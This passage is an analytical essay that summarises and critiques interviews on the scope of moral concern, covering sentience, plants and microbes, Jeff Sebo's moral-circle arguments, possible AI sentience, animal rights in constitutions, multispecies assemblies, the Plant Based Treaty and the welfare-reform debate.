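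Meijer didn't want to pick one principle and spoke instead of everyday care and being useful to others. Woodhouse asked what might matter to an octopus, which may live alone and probably has no concept of justice. Meijer suggested flourishing as the kind of being it is. Meijer was sure that other animals matter, but said philosophers are too eager to decide from the outside what is good for them and would need to get to know the particular animals.

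Woodhouse argued most directly for his own answer in a conversation with the microbiologist Joan Slonczewski (238). He said people should care about anyone who can be harmed, and that such a being is sentient by definition because it can feel the harm. This argument only works for people who already think that harm has to be felt. Someone who values forests could reject that definition, because a drought harms a tree in the ordinary sense by stunting or killing it, whether or not the tree feels anything.

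### Forests, plants and microbes

Woodhouse told Meijer that people can test his answer by keeping sentience as the criterion and asking which beings have it, or by asking whether something could matter without being sentient.

Anita Krajnc and Nicola Harris (157), who run the Plant Based Treaty campaign, took the second approach. In Sentientism's *This is a critical decade… the calm before the storm*, Krajnc said that trees and forests have rights "in and of themselves" and aren't merely useful to animals. Harris also extends her moral concern to the environment, but partly because forests are home to the animals she wants to protect, a reason Woodhouse could accept without changing his view.

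Krajnc, unlike a strict Sentientist, would have a reason to object if a company wanted to fell a forest that no sentient being lived in or would ever miss. Such forests hardly exist, so the two can usually campaign together. Krajnc called sentience "absolutely important", and Harris said sentient animals should get special consideration. Neither explained how to weigh an old tree against an animal.

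During two years of long Covid, Meijer spent much of the time on a couch, looking at trees and houseplants, and began to write about them as fellow beings. Some recent research suggests that certain plants distinguish their kin from other plants. Meijer said that whether plants are sentient isn't purely an empirical question, because people also have to decide what sentience means. Meijer works on political agency and language, which offer a way to take other beings seriously without settling whether they can suffer.

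Woodhouse often hears "plants feel pain too" from people defending meat. He told Slonczewski that if plants do matter, that is another reason not to eat a pig, because feeding plants to the pig and then eating it uses about ten times as many plants as eating them directly. Meijer added that a plant can lose up to 90% of its body mass before it dies, so harvesting part of one is very different from killing an animal.

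In Sentientism's *MurderBot, Non-violent Protest & Microbial Minds*, Slonczewski took the first test, about which beings are sentient, much further, pointing out that bacteria learn, count one another and behave in ways that look altruistic. Thinking and feeling depend on molecules, and intelligence has evolved more than once, in vertebrates and octopuses, for example. Slonczewski therefore doubted that anyone can draw a line between beings that feel and things that don't, and wondered whether even a rock has some kind of experience when a hammer hits it.

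Woodhouse's better reply was that some concepts apply only at certain levels of organisation. Digestion depends on molecules too, but no single molecule digests anything. He also worried that "if everything matters", nothing does. That doesn't follow, since a rock could matter a little and a pig a great deal. Slonczewski replied that people can respect everything and still see differences. But a criterion that includes every object doesn't help anyone choose between them, and Slonczewski didn't offer another way to rank them.

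### Sebo and the size of the moral circle

Jeff Sebo (229) had doubts about the metaphor in his book's title. In Sentientism's *Just How Big Should “The Moral Circle” Be?*, he said that a circle seems to put humanity at the centre and other beings closer to it the more they resemble humans. He considered a sphere and a cone, but kept the circle because he thought the book would alienate readers even without a new metaphor. People who extend moral concern to whatever seems similar to themselves will probably include chimpanzees long before octopuses, even if an octopus can suffer just as badly.

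Sebo described three views about what a being needs to matter. The first is that it needs sentience, the capacity for experiences that feel good or bad. The second is that consciousness is enough, even without such feelings. The third is that agency is enough, so a being that sets and pursues its own goals could matter without having any experiences. Sebo leans towards the first view because he finds it hard to see what is at stake for a being if nothing feels good or bad to it. He counts emotional and intellectual feelings as well as bodily ones.

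A defender of agency would say that a being with goals already cares about something. Sebo replied that the dispute is about what it takes to value a thing. A robot could seek out its charger without feeling any need for it. But he admitted that humans may be poor judges of this, because they experience their own goals consciously and so consciousness is bound to seem important to them.

A well-known thought experiment from the philosopher David Chalmers supports the second view. He imagines Vulcans, named after the unemotional aliens in *Star Trek*, who are conscious but never feel anything good or bad. If Vulcans matter, then beings can matter without being sentient. Sebo is drawn to the idea that they matter, but suspects that he isn't imagining the case properly. When he pictures a conscious being with preferences and goals, he can't help picturing some satisfaction or frustration too.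 He added that people might still have reason to treat Vulcans well, as practice for treating sentient beings well. His explanation shows how the intuition could be mistaken, but his difficulty imagining Vulcans is weak evidence about what we would owe them.

Woodhouse also brought up an earlier guest, Josh Gellers, who challenges the search for the right property. On a relational view, what people owe to others depends on the relationships between them. Sebo accepted part of the criticism, agreeing that humans have long chosen a property they happen to have, such as reason or language, and later replaced it with a slightly more inclusive one. But he thinks relationships alone can't determine what people owe to others, because relationships depend on properties. Two beings can have a bond of affection only if each is capable of affection, and a person can have power only over somebody who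 is vulnerable in some way.

He would combine the two approaches, and drew on feminist care ethics, which holds that power over someone creates responsibilities whether or not the powerful person wants them. This is a good answer to anyone who hopes to avoid questions about minds altogether. It is a weaker answer to the view that relationships determine how much a person owes to beings who already qualify for moral consideration, but Sebo largely accepts that view anyway.

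Because experts disagree about all of this, Sebo proposes that people should give at least some consideration to any being with a realistic, non-negligible chance of mattering. He expected this rule to cover all vertebrates, many invertebrates and some AI systems of the near future. To his surprise and distress, he found that it might also cover plants, fungi and microbes.

Even photons might count morally. Many philosophers think consciousness is enough for a being to count, and panpsychists think all matter is conscious. Sebo says about 7% of professional philosophers accept panpsychism or lean towards it. If someone gave each claim a 10% chance and treated them as independent, they would give a photon a 1% chance of counting. There are so many particles that even this small chance could outweigh every other concern.

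Woodhouse suggested that a photon might have some minimal consciousness without being able to feel good or bad. Sebo agreed that there are arguments like this against spending everything on the welfare of electrons, though he wouldn't dismiss the possibility that people owe particles something. The word "negligible" is the weak point in his rule, because a reader can set the threshold to exclude whichever beings seem absurd to include. Sebo warned that clever people have often been wrong in "conveniently exclusionary ways".

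Sebo argued that humans can't always come first, whether or not every being in the moral circle matters equally, a question he left open. If all beings matter equally, the world's fruit flies easily outweigh its humans. If a human matters more than a fly because of her richer mind, enough flies will still outweigh her, and a sufficiently sophisticated AI might matter more than she does. In practice, he would keep a robust set of rights as a check on people who make these calculations in their own favour.

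### AI as a possible subject, and as a force in animals' lives

Some guests ask whether AI systems could deserve moral consideration, while others are more concerned with how AI will affect animals. These issues are separate, since software with no feelings could still help a company run a chicken farm or help put that company out of business.

Jack Waverley (235) would include AI if it became sentient. This applies Woodhouse's criterion, which doesn't explain how to tell whether an AI is sentient. Sebo described a method researchers use for animals. They compare conscious and unconscious processing in humans, identify the behaviour and anatomy that go with consciousness, and look for similar signs in other species. If an animal nurses its wounds, responds to painkillers or accepts some pain in return for a reward, that is evidence, though not proof.

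Behaviour is much weaker evidence in AI. Woodhouse pointed out to Slonczewski that developers have trained AI systems to behave like humans, although the systems are very different underneath. Sebo therefore looks for design features he associates with consciousness, such as attention, memory, self-awareness and a "global workspace" that coordinates the other parts. But even a conscious AI might not have good and bad feelings, whereas a shared evolutionary history makes it reasonable to presume that a conscious animal does.

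In 2025 Sebo saw little evidence that existing large language models were conscious or sentient. He also saw no clear technical barrier to building systems with all the features on his list, and thought companies might create consciousness by accident while pursuing intelligence.

Slonczewski said that people are "almost too ready" to consider AIs sentient, but regards AI as a form of life that is still evolving and will probably become sentient. Woodhouse asked whether somebody so open-minded about microbes should be equally open-minded about ChatGPT now. Slonczewski thought ChatGPT might be heading towards sentience, but called current AI narrow and microbes remarkably sophisticated.

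Slonczewski expects societies to need laws about AI before anyone can tell whether it feels. Slonczewski told Mindplex's *AI Personhood… Now?* that the focus of the novel *Minds in Transit* had shifted to its AI characters and how non-human "things" gain human rights. The novel includes two ways to decide legal status without knowing what feels. One society declares everything smaller than a certain gemstone non-sentient, which leaves its tiny sentient drones without papers. In another, a machine becomes a person by suing for personhood and winning. The lawsuit is a more sensible test than size, but it rewards intelligence, so a clever machine without feelings could pass while a pig, or a suffering machine that couldn't argue, would fail.

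Ronen Bar (226), founder of The Moral Alignment Center, is concerned with both issues because the beings he wants AI development to benefit include any digital minds that turn out to be sentient. Sentientism's *Artificial Sentience* page lists his interview as "If AIs Are Sentient They Will Know Suffering is Bad". A sentient AI may know that its own suffering is bad and still not care about anyone else's, just as humans know what pain is like and still farm animals.

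Kat Woods (166) argues that an aligned artificial general intelligence would end factory farming. Such an AI could do roughly any intellectual task a human can, and would act on the goals or values its developers intended. Woods's claim depends on whose values the AI follows, not on whether it can feel. An AI serving people who want cheap meat and don't much mind how farmers produce it could make factory farms more efficient. It could also give them meat without animals, which would help even if their values stayed the same.

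Meijer expects the worse outcome as long as prejudice against other species persists, because technology will mainly reflect that prejudice. Meijer also complained that AI projects attract research funding that could go to work on animals or the climate. When Woodhouse asked whether AIs might deserve a place in political assemblies, Meijer admitted to not having thought about it enough.

### A constitution, an assembly and a treaty

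Guests differ on what they would change first to make a better world. The legal scholars John Adenitire and Raffael Fasel (241) would start with constitutions. In Sentientism's *Should Constitutions Protect All Sentient Beings?* (2025), Fasel calls constitutions the most fundamental documents in a legal system and notes how hard they are to amend. This difficulty would make constitutional protection for animals durable, but also hard to win.

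Their argument starts from the familiar principle that constitutions should secure government in the interests of the governed. Humans govern animals too, through laws that determine where they can live and whether people may kill them. According to the Cambridge Law Faculty, the two authors would rethink fundamental rights, proportionality, the rule of law and democracy to include all governed sentient beings. Courts use proportionality to test whether a restriction on a right goes further than its purpose justifies. If animals had a right to life, a government planning to cull badgers would have to show that nothing milder would work.

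Adenitire and Fasel want constitutions to protect animals' bodily integrity and liberty and, according to Practice Source's *Why Animal Sentience Must Be Used to Reform Constitutions*, to give sentient beings an equal right to democratic participation. Oxford Law Faculty's *Bonavero Discussion Group* lists some precedents: court recognition of wild animals' rights in Ecuador, Swiss votes on rights for primates, and proposed bills of rights for animals in Finland. The interview's chapter times show that Adenitire and Fasel spent 20 minutes on which rights constitutions should provide and less than three and a half on how to achieve this.

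Meijer would change who takes part in decisions. *Multispecies Assemblies* describes a form of direct democracy modelled on the citizens' assembly, whose organisers choose members by lottery and give them information and time to discuss a problem. Some beings would speak for themselves, possibly city animals and birds that already have close contact with people. Humans would spend time with animals that can't or don't want to take part, and then represent them. Humans would also speak for plants, ecosystems and future generations, so the assembly would include members that Woodhouse's criterion leaves out.

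Animals would take part without words. People might alter a landscape, watch how the animals respond, and adjust their plans. Meijer also counts resistance as a political act and mentioned VINE, a sanctuary where animals and humans govern together. Humans would still have to interpret the animals' responses, and could find whatever suited them. Meijer replies that people already understand one another through much more than words, and that treating every other species as unknowable is a prejudice. This makes communication with a dog or a familiar crow plausible, but it doesn't settle what an assembly should do when the cats and the birds want different things.

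The Plant Based Treaty would change what people eat, but it requires much less agreement about who matters. Harris described two goals in 2023. One is a global agreement, alongside the Paris climate accords, to halt the growth of animal agriculture and shift food production to plants. The other is to make plant-based meals the default in institutions such as schools, universities and hospitals. Edinburgh and Norwich were among the cities that had signed, though Harris called signing "just the very first step".

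Krajnc's best evidence came from New York's public hospitals, which serve plant-based meals unless a patient asks for something else. She reported 60% uptake and high satisfaction. Patients can eat these meals without changing their views on animals, which makes the treaty the easiest of the three proposals to start on. But it would give the animals that remain on farms no new legal rights, and a future city council could reverse it.

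### Do welfare reforms help or distract?

John Sanbonmatsu (244) thinks the animal movement has spent 50 years on the wrong goal. In Sentientism's *Have We Fallen for the Greatest Deception?*, he said that since Peter Singer wrote *Animal Liberation*, activists have mostly tried to reduce suffering and have "completely failed". Humans kill about 80 billion land animals a year for food. He thinks the fundamental wrong is exploitation and violence, and that suffering is only a consequence. A campaign against factory farms implies that other farms are acceptable, though they also kill their animals.

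He rejects only the welfare reforms that "mystify" the problem, such as cage-free eggs. He argued that these eggs give people an excuse to stop thinking about the hens, even if they don't buy them, because it is enough to know that the eggs exist and to imagine buying them if they were cheaper.

Woodhouse shares Sanbonmatsu's goal but raised in-ovo sexing as a hard case. Egg producers can now use this technique to identify male embryos inside the egg, so hatcheries don't have to kill male chicks after they hatch. Woodhouse struggled to see how this could be anything but good. Sanbonmatsu agreed with him that reforms must not obscure the main problem, and later said the goal has to be zero animals killed rather than fewer billions.

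Sebo gives the best reply in defence of gradual reform, although he made it more than six months before Sanbonmatsu's interview. He combines a radical long-term aim with what he calls an "incrementalist theory of change". He argues that people currently lack the knowledge, capacity and political will to do everything they owe to other beings, so they should start with cheap policies that benefit humans, animals and the environment together. Examples include wildlife corridors, glass that birds can see, and subsidies and regulations that favour plant-based food. He thinks each success will make the next one easier, and that each generation can go further than the last.

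Sanbonmatsu's objection doesn't apply to most of these policies. A subsidy that shifts farmers from pigs to beans doesn't imply that there is a kind way to kill a pig. The dispute is about reforms like cage-free eggs, which improve an industry without shrinking it, and it depends on the factual question of whether people who accept such a reform become more or less willing to end animal farming. Sanbonmatsu's evidence of failure doesn't answer this question, because the number of animals killed might have risen faster without the reforms. He also pointed out that for thousands of years writers have condemned the killing of animals. That supports his claim that factory farming isn't the root of the problem, but it also suggests that naming the problem clearly hasn't been enough to solve it.

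Gradual reform has a drawback even for someone who accepts Sebo's reasoning. *Sacrificing Humans for Insects and AI*, a critical review of his book and two others, finds that all three contain arguments with radical implications but recommend fairly conservative near-term steps. If insects and farmed animals matter as much as Sebo's principles suggest, a plan that takes several generations leaves an enormous number of them to suffer in the meantime. Sebo can answer that a faster plan would fail, though Sanbonmatsu would say that gradual reform has already failed.
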